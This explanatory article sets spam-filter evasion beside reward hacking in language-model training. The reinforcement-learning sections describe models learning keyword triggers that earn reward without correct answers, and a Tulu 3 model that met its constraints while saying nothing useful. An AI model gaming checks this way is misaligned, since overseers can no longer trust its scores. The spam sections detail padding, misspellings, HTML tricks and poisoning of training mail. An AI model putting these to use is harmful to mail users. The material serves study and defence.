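# Word-based checks under optimization: spam filters, moderation blocklists and reward functions

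## What word-based checks are and how reinforcement learning uses them

A word-based check, also called a lexical check, tests a text for particular words, characters or fixed strings, not for what the text means or does. Email filters apply such checks to incoming mail, social platforms apply them to posts, and AI developers use them to measure and train language models by checking their output. The checks are fast and need little computing power, anyone can read their rules, and they often work well on ordinary text. They tend to fail once someone benefits from passing them. For example, a spammer who works out which words a filter blocks will avoid using them. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, even when nobody is trying to evade the check. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well.

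The simplest example is a banned-word list, which fails any text that contains a listed word. *MaXIFE* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions in several languages, uses a graded version. A response scores 1.0 with no forbidden words, 0.7 with one, 0.1 with two, and zero with three or more. If the instruction forbids "cat" and "dog", a response that mentions a cat at home scores 0.7. The rule treats "cats" as "cat", but "feline" would not lower the score.

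A weighted word score gives points for words and adds them up. Naive Bayes spam filters work roughly this way, estimating a weight for each word from mail that people have already sorted. *MaXIFE* includes a small hand-made example in which the instruction is to use "cat" and "dog" at least twice each, and "cat" more often than "dog". A response gets 0.3 for containing both words, 0.15 for each word that reaches the minimum, and 0.4 if "cat" appears more often. A response that uses "cat" three times and "dog" twice therefore gets the full 1.0, whatever else it contains.

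The third example is a string match against an answer key. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, a program extracts the final number from the model's answer to a school mathematics problem and compares it with the reference answer. This check can also go wrong because it compares characters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, points out that a string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are equal. But passing a string match on a hard problem usually requires solving the problem, whereas anybody can satisfy a keyword list by typing a listed word such as "cat".

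### Texts that respond to the check

Suppose an operator tries a filter on 10,000 old messages and it sorts 99 percent of them correctly. The senders wrote those messages before the filter existed, and the filter will be as accurate on next month's mail only if that mail is similar. If senders can see what gets through, they will copy the few bad messages that the filter missed and rewrite the ones it caught. More of the mail will then be messages that the filter sorts wrongly, even though the filter itself has not changed.

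The 99 percent figure measures how common the filter's errors were in the archive, not how easily someone can produce more of them. A filter that misses one message in a thousand, always because of the same simple trick, may do worse against spammers than one that misses one in fifty for no reason anyone can find.

An evader is a person who alters a text so that it passes a filter or a moderation rule. Evaders cannot change everything. A spam message, for example, must keep its payload, the part it needs to serve its purpose, such as a link or an offer that a reader can understand.

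*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives an economic model of the same situation. Someone fits a prediction formula to clean data, and the people it scores then alter their own measured features at a cost. When the cost grows with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the formula. The weights are squared because a heavier weight both gives people more reason to alter a feature and makes each unit of alteration move the score further. In a weighted word score, an evader therefore has the most reason to add or drop the most informative words.

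Evidence on this gap is limited for language models. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every published error rate for a verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output earns reward, comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas outputs keep changing during training. They cite one verifier, working without a reference answer, that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. That result was measured outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi describe the same decline in verifiers with a reference answer as a hypothesis.

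The general rule here is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper separates a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Large gaps are easy to produce with a keyword score, because a text that contains only the keyword can get full marks.

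Goodhart's law can apply even without an opponent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind the law. In the adversarial mechanism, someone with their own aims, such as a spammer, exploits the measure. The extremal mechanism requires only hard optimization, which can push outputs into a range where the measure no longer correlates with the goal.

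### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A check makes a wrong acceptance when it passes a text it should reject, and a wrong rejection when it rejects a text it should pass. The more usual terms, "false positive" and "false negative", switch meanings between fields. In writing on spam, a positive is a finding of spam, so a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. In writing on reinforcement learning, a positive is a reward, so a false positive is an incorrect answer that earns one. Writers in both fields tend to warn that false positives are the worse error, but these are wrong rejections in spam filtering and wrong acceptances in reinforcement learning.

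Sometimes a check wrongly accepts a text because of a particular feature, such as a keyword. This feature is called the trigger. An evader or a training process can find a trigger and use it again, which it can't do with a random error.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which an automatic check of each answer supplies the reward. Earlier training usually relied on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. Half of its 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with an answer key. The other half set explicit constraints, such as words to include or avoid, and a small program for each type of constraint tested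 whether the response met it.

Many later systems combine such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepSeekMath*. One round goes as follows. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The verifier then gives each answer a reward r. Next, the algorithm compares each answer with its group by computing an advantage:

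A = (r − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits this change in two ways. It caps the effect of any single update, and it applies a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

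An example with a deliberately bad verifier shows what this does. The question is 7 × 8, and the verifier rewards any answer that contains the word "therefore". Of four answers, three give 56 without the keyword. The fourth reads "Therefore it is 54". The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25. The accepted answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each of the others 0.25 below it, so the variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the three correct answers gets about −0.58. (This divides by the size of the group, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by three instead would give 1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs.)

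In the basic version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues assign the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The algorithm does not identify which token earned the reward, so it reinforces "54" in an accepted answer as strongly as "therefore". Over thousands of questions, "54" appears about as often in rejected answers as in accepted ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. The increases for "therefore" add up because it appears in every accepted answer and no rejected one.

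The algebra gives the same result in general. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the average update for pass/fail rewards. If p is the probability that an answer passes, and S is the direction in parameter space that makes a given answer more probable, the update, before the brakes, points along

√(p(1 − p)) × (average S of accepted answers − average S of rejected answers)

This expression has no term for correctness. Training makes whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones more common, whether that is sound arithmetic or a single word.

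A toy policy shows how quickly this happens. Its only parameter is the log-odds of using the keyword, and it starts with a 25 percent chance of using it. For this policy, the difference between the two averages is exactly 1, so an update with step size 1 raises the log-odds by √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The chance of using the keyword rises to 34 percent after one update, 45 percent after two and 58 percent after three. Real models have billions of parameters and take much smaller steps, but the chance moves in the same direction.

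The fewer answers in a group pass, the more strongly training reinforces each one that does. If one answer in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.87, compared with 1.73 for one in four. If none or all of them pass, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a mathematics run that followed training on constraint checks, where the share of prompts with both passes and failures fell from 33.6 to 1.6 percent within 20 steps. With a keyword trigger, the policy therefore has to produce the word by chance at least once before training can reinforce it.

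### When reward and correctness part

The training reward is the score that the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score that the designer would give with full knowledge. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that repeated rounds of GRPO with pass/fail rewards raise the probability of success above that of the reference model. Success in the proof means a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies wrong answers that the verifier accepts, along with everything else that passes.

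*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when the verifier's reward diverges from actual correctness. RLVR maximizes the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which includes both correct answers and wrongly accepted ones. Suppose this share rises from 40 to 60 percent of all answers while wrong acceptances grow from a tenth of the accepted answers to half of them. The reward rises, but correct answers fall from 36 to 30 percent of all answers. The paper also shows that no monitor can detect this problem from the training record alone, even with the verifier's verdicts, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. In the paper's experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell.

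Word-based rewards can still be a good choice. DeepSeek chose rules over neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack the neural ones in large training runs. Its rules were simple text checks. For mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the key. Another rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between fixed tags. Trained with these rules and with test cases for code, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Formatting alone can't easily explain a gain that large.

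The constraint checks in *Tulu 3* had a more mixed record. They raised the smaller model's score on a test of instruction following from 81.1 to 82.4. But in some runs with a weak KL penalty, the model satisfied the constraints while writing nothing meaningful. Even in one of the samples the team presents as sound, the model answered a request for the length of a pen in five paragraphs with only the labels "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, without giving a length.

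Instead of a word-based check, a developer can use a judge, which is a language model that acts as the verifier. The developer can also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that the judge marks as met or not met. A judge responds to more than fixed strings, but it can also have triggers.

The update strengthens whatever passes the check, so what the model learns depends heavily on the check. The question is which properties of a check still hold after the people or models that gain from passing it have adapted to it, and which of those a reward function can have. Spam filters faced determined evaders long before anyone trained a language model with a keyword check.

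## Spam filters that scored words, and the innocent words spammers added

In the 1990s, email users could filter junk mail by writing rules, such as one that discarded any message containing "Free Money". Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that few users could write reliable rules, that the rules needed constant revision as junk mail changed, and that a rule could only give a yes-or-no result. They wanted a degree of confidence, because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse for a user than seeing a piece of junk.

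Their alternative was a naive Bayes filter, which used word counts from sorted mail to estimate the probability that a new message was junk. The filter blocked a message only if the probability exceeded 99.9 percent. After training on 1,538 messages, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk among 251 later messages, and 97.1 percent of what it blocked was junk. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases made little difference, but adding about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, raised the two figures to 98.3 and 100 percent. In a separate trial on one user's mail for a week, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly rejected 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", and the filter, which counted words, could not take account of why they were there.

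Statistical filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* (2002), and by December of that year he had counted more than 30 of them. Graham had earlier spent about six months writing rules to detect spam. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly rejected 1.2 percent of his other mail, but the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. A statistical filter that he trained on about 4,000 messages of each kind missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. It also learned signs of spam that he would not have looked for, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page, which was as strong a sign as any pornographic term.

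### How added words change the score

For a message with words w1 to wn, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that it is spam:

P(spam | message) / P(legit | message) = P(spam) / P(legit) × P(w1 | spam) / P(w1 | legit) × … × P(wn | spam) / P(wn | legit)

The first fraction on the right is the ratio of spam to legitimate mail overall. Each of the others shows how much more common one word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Multiplying them assumes that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. This is the "naive" part, since words like "free" and "money" often go together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

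score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wi | spam) / P(wi | legit)]

Each word has a fixed weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. Word order has no effect on the total, so ten innocent words at the bottom of an advertisement count as much as the same ten words in a letter from a friend.

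In Graham's mail, "madam" and "promotion" each had a spam probability of 0.99, which gives each word a weight of ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.60. "Investment" had a probability of 0.857, which gives a weight of 1.79. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term of the score is zero, and a message with these three words scores 10.98. Graham blocked any message with a spam probability above 0.9, which corresponds to a score of ln 9, or 2.20.

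The spammer then adds "shortest", "mandatory", "sorry" and "very", whose weights are −3.00, −3.00, −2.41 and −1.75. The score falls to 7.97, 4.97, 2.56 and finally 0.80, which is low enough for the message to pass with the whole offer still in it.

Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam got through because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a friend. He thought spammers would struggle to do this on purpose if each user trained a separate filter, because each person's innocent words are different. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7 percent of spam. Spammers had begun to add random dictionary words and passages from books and news articles, but his filter scored most of these words as neutral, so they had little effect.

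### Good words chosen without feedback

Large email providers often used one filter for everybody. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to get past such a filter. They trained on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested on 10,000 that other users received in the first week of May.

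They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, which also adds up word weights but sets them differently. They adjusted both to reject 10 percent of legitimate mail. Some of the users' labels were wrong, so 10 percent is less high than it seems, and the filters were easier to beat at 5 percent. At the 10 percent setting, the maximum entropy filter accepted 31 percent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

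Lowd and Meek then used the word weights to calculate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words raised the spam score on average. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so in the filters' training data an arbitrary dictionary word was more likely to have come from spam than from a legitimate message. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports a similar failure from his own tests in 2004. He added random words to a short spam, and his filter, POPFile, let only 0.04 percent of the altered copies through.

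Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), got a different result. They took one short advertisement for anti-spyware software and made 1,000 padded copies for each number of added words they tested. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, passed 858 of the 1,000 copies with 400 random dictionary words. Common English words worked in smaller numbers. With 50 of them, SpamBayes marked 984 copies as "unsure", and with 100 it passed 943. But CRM114, a filter that looks at sequences of words, blocked every copy. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training mail or scoring may explain why their result differs from Graham-Cumming's. Their test was also weak because, as Graham-Cumming points out, the messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

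A spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 common English words to get past the Hotmail filters, depending on the source of the word list. Lowd and Meek needed far fewer when they ranked words by how often they appeared in ordinary English relative to a public archive of spam. With this ranking, 112 words from old Reuters news articles were enough to get past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 words from 1992 Usenet discussions were enough for the maximum entropy filter. The ranking method resembles the way naive Bayes computes its weights, so a spammer can partly reconstruct the filter from public text without sending it any messages.

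These are the best figures for each filter, though. A spammer needed 735 words from the Reuters list against maximum entropy, and 257 from the Usenet list against naive Bayes. Without feedback, a spammer wouldn't know which list to use.

### Good words found with test messages

A spammer who can tell which messages get through can work out which added words help. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender know when someone opens the message. He trained a second filter on which messages had arrived and found a small set of words that could get spam past the first.

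Some of these words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were innocent only in Graham-Cumming's own mail. Another participant in the online discussion *spam classification breaker* said this was one reason personal filters are hard to beat. Graham-Cumming replied that he had also collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and his filter rated about 40 percent of them as purely innocent. This was less effective than the test messages but needed no feedback, so even a personal filter's good words are not entirely secret.

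Lowd and Meek developed a more efficient search, in which the spammer only needs to know whether each test message gets through. The spammer starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked version. Any word that gets it through has a negative weight.

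A longer search also finds the strongest good words. The spammer adds a suspicious word to the barely blocked message and then tries each good word with it. Only good words that outweigh the suspicious one get the message through. Repeating this with other suspicious words narrows the list.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

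| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The longer search makes more sense against a filter that protects many accounts. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

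The maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, was slightly harder to beat than naive Bayes without feedback and about three times easier with it, because of how it sets its weights. A naive Bayes weight depends only on how often that word occurs in each kind of mail. Maximum entropy sets all the weights together to sort the training messages as well as possible, and can give a few informative words very large weights. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam through. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters, but the most extreme was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. A spammer who found the −0.63 word would have almost two thirds of the total needed. Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which people have more reason to alter heavily weighted features, predicts the same weakness.

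Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by penalizing large weights more strongly during training. Spammers then needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A stronger penalty might have helped further while lowering accuracy on unpadded mail.

### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter often. They simulated spammers who added words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, until a message passed or had 100 extra words. Against the original filters, this cut the amount of blocked spam by 63 to 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for maximum entropy. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 additional messages in which the spam was padded in the same way, and duplicated these messages to give them more weight. After retraining, the amount of spam each filter blocked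 was within 1.4 percent of its level before the attack, whether or not the spam was padded. Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates by performance on the test data, which may have slightly inflated the result.

The larger limitation is that the simulated spammers kept using the same list after the retraining, whereas real spammers could look for new words. Lowd and Meek say that retraining helps only if it happens faster than spammers can find new lists, which they "assume (and hope!)" is possible. They are sceptical of two other defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could hide the words in plausible paragraphs. A filter could also give deliberately inconsistent answers to test messages, but spammers could repeat each test and average the results.

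### Whether poisoning mattered in practice

People in the industry called these tricks "Bayesian poisoning" and disagreed about whether they worked. Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter called poisoning a serious problem, while the makers of Bayesian filters said it had little effect. In 2006 he judged it "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Random words did not work, and operators could stop searches that relied on test messages by denying spammers feedback, for example by not loading remote images. Regular retraining would deal with much of the rest.

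He also tested a new attack on the training data. The attacker sends many spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to fill the filter's records with unique words and so lower the spam probability of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams through. The share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.8 percent to just under 97 percent.

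Experience with working filters supports him to some extent. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, describe a company-wide filter that blocked 98 to 99 percent of spam for more than a year. But that result covers only the spam the filter received, and many spammers may not have tried very hard to evade it.

Later in 2006, Graham-Cumming helped show that a simple attack could still succeed if a filter's design allowed it. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word in a message. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a drug advertisement that POPFile had blocked. In the user's mail, "one" was only slightly more common in legitimate messages, with probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464, so each copy lowered the spam score by about 0.14. The advertisement had started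 about 8.7 above even odds, so some 60 copies would have brought it level. With 1,000, POPFile gave it a negligible probability of being spam.

Limiting how many times a word can count in one message would prevent this. But correcting the filter's mistakes caused a different problem. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three more spams padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", then marked them as spam after POPFile let them through. POPFile now counted these words as signs of spam, and it rejected a friendly message that thanked the user for an email and ended with "Have a nice week-end!"

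### Corrupting the training mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack meant to make a filter block legitimate mail, whereas good-word attacks were meant to get spam through. The attacker sends messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The user correctly marks them as spam, the filter trains on them, and it starts blocking legitimate messages that contain the same words. The spammer can gain from this because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may turn the filter off.

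The attack targeted SpamBayes, which gives each word a score of s / (s + h) before some smoothing, where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, s becomes 101 / 5,101, or 0.0198, while h stays at 0.004, so the score rises to 0.83. The same attack raises the score of a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore has the most effect on fairly rare words that appear in the user's normal mail.

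In the experiment, each attack message contained about 90,000 words from Usenet posts. When such messages made up 1 percent of the 10,000 training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1 percent figure understates the attack's size. At 2 percent of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who monitored message length would easily notice such long messages.

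In a more focused version, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the bid will probably use. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, guessing 30 percent of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the targets.

As a defence, Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each incoming message and discarded any message that made the filter much worse at recognizing legitimate mail. In a preliminary test, this method caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and discarded none of 120 ordinary spams. The method failed against the focused attack, because the harm appears only when the target message arrives. Frequent retraining is a good defence against padding, but it also gives outsiders regular chances to change the filter.

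### Scoring parts of a message separately

Graham suggested in 2003 that a filter might check whether the suspicious words in a message were close together. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) developed a related idea in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. They divided each message into segments, scored each one, and classified the message as spam if any segment looked like spam. Innocent words in one segment could no longer offset suspicious words in another.

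They tested this on 36,674 emails in order of arrival, training on one batch and testing on the next. They padded half of the spam in each test batch with up to 500 good words, and set every filter so that 90 percent of the messages it blocked were spam. The results depended heavily on how they divided the messages. Ordinary logistic regression, which scores the whole message, caught 98.6 percent of spam without padding and 56.7 percent with 500 added words. Splitting each message in half and scoring the halves separately caught 97.2 percent and 67.3 percent.

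The best method sorted words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups, regardless of their position, and treated each group as a segment. The good words a spammer added, however many there were, went into the innocent group and left the suspicious group unchanged. The share of spam the method caught fell only from 96.3 to 92.7 percent.

An even simpler defence is to ignore innocent words altogether. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this too, and adding innocent words to spam then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about 76 percent of spam. Innocent words are useful evidence in ordinary mail, even though anyone can add them.

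The share of spam caught by the method that cut messages in half dropped to 50.6 percent when the researchers scattered good words throughout the message instead of putting them at the end. They also tested an attacker who knew the training data and the exact words the filter used, and who added every good word on the list to every spam. The filter that grouped words by type still caught about 74 percent of spam, and 77 percent of the messages it blocked were spam. For logistic regression, those figures were 6 percent and 11 percent. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

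Separate scoring still had an advantage over retraining because it did not need examples of the attack. Retraining also worked well in the experiments. Padding half of the training spam with just 10 good words greatly reduced the effect of adding 500 to the test spam. With 30 or more in the training spam, padding the test spam even made it easier to catch. This happened because the padding in both sets came from the same list of good words, which a real spammer could change.

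Padding can still work against filters that do more than add up word weights. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tested several neural networks, including a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Adding whole sentences lowered the transformer's accuracy more than changing individual words or characters did. Replacing words with synonyms had almost no effect on any of the filters.

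Spammers can also avoid suspicious words, which leaves a filter that scores each word separately with nothing to detect. Graham thought in 2003 that rewriting spam in less suspicious language was the only approach likely to beat Bayesian filters. He did not expect spammers' software to manage it, because "It would take AI to do that." Language models have made such rewriting easy, and Josten and Weis (2024) tested the widely used filter SpamAssassin on spam that a model had reworded, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. Before language models, spammers often kept the suspicious words and tried to disguise them.

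## Disguised spellings, image spam and the lifetime of filter rules

A disguise works because a filter splits the message's character codes into words, while a reader sees the text as a mail program displays it and can recognize a word from its rough shape. A reader still recognizes "M@dam" as "madam", but a filter has no weight for that spelling if it was absent from the filter's training data.

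In the example from Graham's mail, "madam", "promotion" and "investment" gave a message a score of 10.98, and the filter blocked anything above 2.20. If the spammer writes "m@dam" and "pr0motion" and the filter treats unknown words as neutral, only "investment" still counts. The score falls to 1.79, and the message gets through without the spammer adding any words.

### Disguised spellings

Graham-Cumming's 2004 talk, *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, included an update on "How to spell V*I*A*G*R*A this week". SpamAssassin adds up points from hundreds of hand-written rules and usually treats a total above 5 as spam. It had rules for such spellings, and *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, quotes one that matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra".

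Listing every misspelling is impractical. If each of the six letters in "Viagra" has three lookalikes, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to write the word. An optional asterisk in each of the five gaps raises the number to 131,072. A statistical filter works somewhat better, because it can learn a new spelling from a few reported messages. The disguised word is then stronger evidence of spam than the plain word was, since hardly anyone writes "m@dam" to a friend. But the spammer can switch to another spelling.

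Normalizing the text before checking it works better. The filter replaces each lookalike with the letter it resembles and deletes symbols between letters, which turns all 131,072 spellings into one, including those that no spammer has used yet. This can cause wrong rejections, because a filter that also deletes spaces to catch "V i a g r a" will find the drug name "Cialis" in "social issues". The filter will also miss any lookalike that is not in its table, and spammers can choose from more than 100,000 characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters.

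Some filters don't split text into words. A compression-based filter builds one statistical model of spam and another of legitimate mail, then tests which compresses a new message into fewer bits. It works on the stream of characters, so one altered letter disturbs only the predictions near it. In tests in the mid-2000s, such filters did better than conventional learned filters, but their models were large and could contain pieces of people's email.

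### Text hidden in HTML

HTML, the code that controls the layout of web pages and many emails, gave spammers other ways to disguise a word. They could put a comment, which mail programs do not display, in the middle of "free", or write the letter "e" as a numeric code. In 2003, 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail used numeric codes for ordinary letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so filters could treat the codes as a sign of spam, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Spammers had many more ways to split words with comments and other tags, some hard to detect, and the share of Hotmail's spam that used this trick grew from 7 to 15 percent over the same period.

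Graham-Cumming (2003) described a more elaborate trick, in which the spammer cut the text into narrow vertical strips and put each strip in its own table column. The mail program displayed the columns side by side, so the reader saw ordinary sentences. A filter that read the code from top to bottom got fragments such as "it", "ir" and "nt". Deleting the HTML tags would not have helped, because the fragments would still have been in the wrong order. An email can also carry both an HTML and a plain-text version of its text, and other spammers put the offer in the HTML version and unrelated text in the plain one.

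A filter can handle the comments, the codes and the table without a separate rule for each if it renders the message, which means laying it out as a mail program would and reading the text from the result. In the 2000s, rendering took too much computing power for a busy mail server.

Rendering also helps with the reverse trick, in which the filter sees text that the reader does not. For example, a spammer can pad a message with innocent words and make them invisible. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) used a rendering engine to study such text, and explains that attackers benefit from hiding it because visible changes made to get past a filter might make recipients suspicious.

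Normalization defeats a whole family of disguises only when the check runs on the text as the reader sees it. Otherwise it undoes only the tricks its designer thought of. Even a filter that renders the message does not meet this condition if it lays the message out differently from the recipient's mail program.

### Message fingerprints

Many filters also look for copies of known spam, whatever words it contains. Providers keep trap addresses that should receive no legitimate mail, and compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from the text, for each message that arrives there. The filter then blocks any other message with the same fingerprint. With a standard fingerprint, changing one character produces a completely different number, so spammers added a few random characters to every copy.

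Fuzzy fingerprints can match messages that differ slightly. Suppose a filter compares messages by their three-word sequences, of which a 100-word message has 98. If the spammer adds a random word at the end, the two versions still share 98 of their 99 distinct sequences. If the spammer instead replaces one word in the middle, three sequences change and the versions share 95 of 101. The spammer has to replace every third word, 33 in all, to leave no sequence intact. The replacements must differ in each copy, and the message must still make sense as an offer. AOL's researchers made such matching harder to evade by using several fingerprints for each message.

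Fingerprints also complement word weights. A spammer who finds a text that gets past the weights can't send it unchanged to millions of people, because the filter will soon recognize the copies. To beat both checks, each copy has to get past the weights and differ enough from the others to avoid a fingerprint match.

### Text in images

Spammers could avoid text filters by putting the offer in a picture. The email's actual text was random enough to defeat fingerprints and harmless enough to defeat word scores. Image spam grew from 10 percent of all spam in April 2006 to 27 percent in October.

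At first, most of the images were on the web, and the emails only linked to them. When providers blocked linked images, spammers attached the images to the emails. Every copy carried the same image, so filters began to match images. Spammers then varied the image at random or cut it into pieces that the mail program put back together.

In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) proposed extracting the text from images with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into character codes, and passing it to an ordinary text classifier. They tested the method on two large collections of spam. At the time, OCR was too slow for most mail servers.

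It also gave spammers a new gap to exploit, since people can read distorted letters that OCR cannot. By 2007, spammers were obscuring the text in their images for this reason. *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) proposed detecting the damage itself, such as broken characters and specks of noise across the letters, but reported only preliminary results. As with Hotmail's answer to numeric codes, a filter does not need to undo a disguise if legitimate senders have no reason to use it.

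### How long filter rules lasted

These examples suggest that each rule works for a while and then stops matching. *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) measured how often this happened by following individual SpamAssassin rules through several years of archived spam. The study covered 495 rules and an average of 38,889 messages a month, according to Irwin and Friedman, who repeated it on other mail in *Spam Construction Trends*. For 236 of the rules, the share of spam that matched fell to zero or nearly zero, which Pu and Webb called extinction. Another 64 kept matching until the end of the study period, which they called co-existence. The remaining 195 fluctuated or showed a mixture of trends.

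Tricks that used HTML to disguise text became common in 2003 and then slowly declined, which Pu and Webb thought was because filters had begun to detect them. Illegal characters in the subject line persisted even though filters checked for them. Pu and Webb thought this might depend on some condition in the spammers' environment.

Irwin and Friedman found even more extinction than Pu and Webb had. They studied 169,274 spam messages, mostly from one personal mail server and a network of schools. Of 634 rules, 316 went extinct and 197 co-existed. But Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, and their definition of extinction also included rules that had hardly ever matched.

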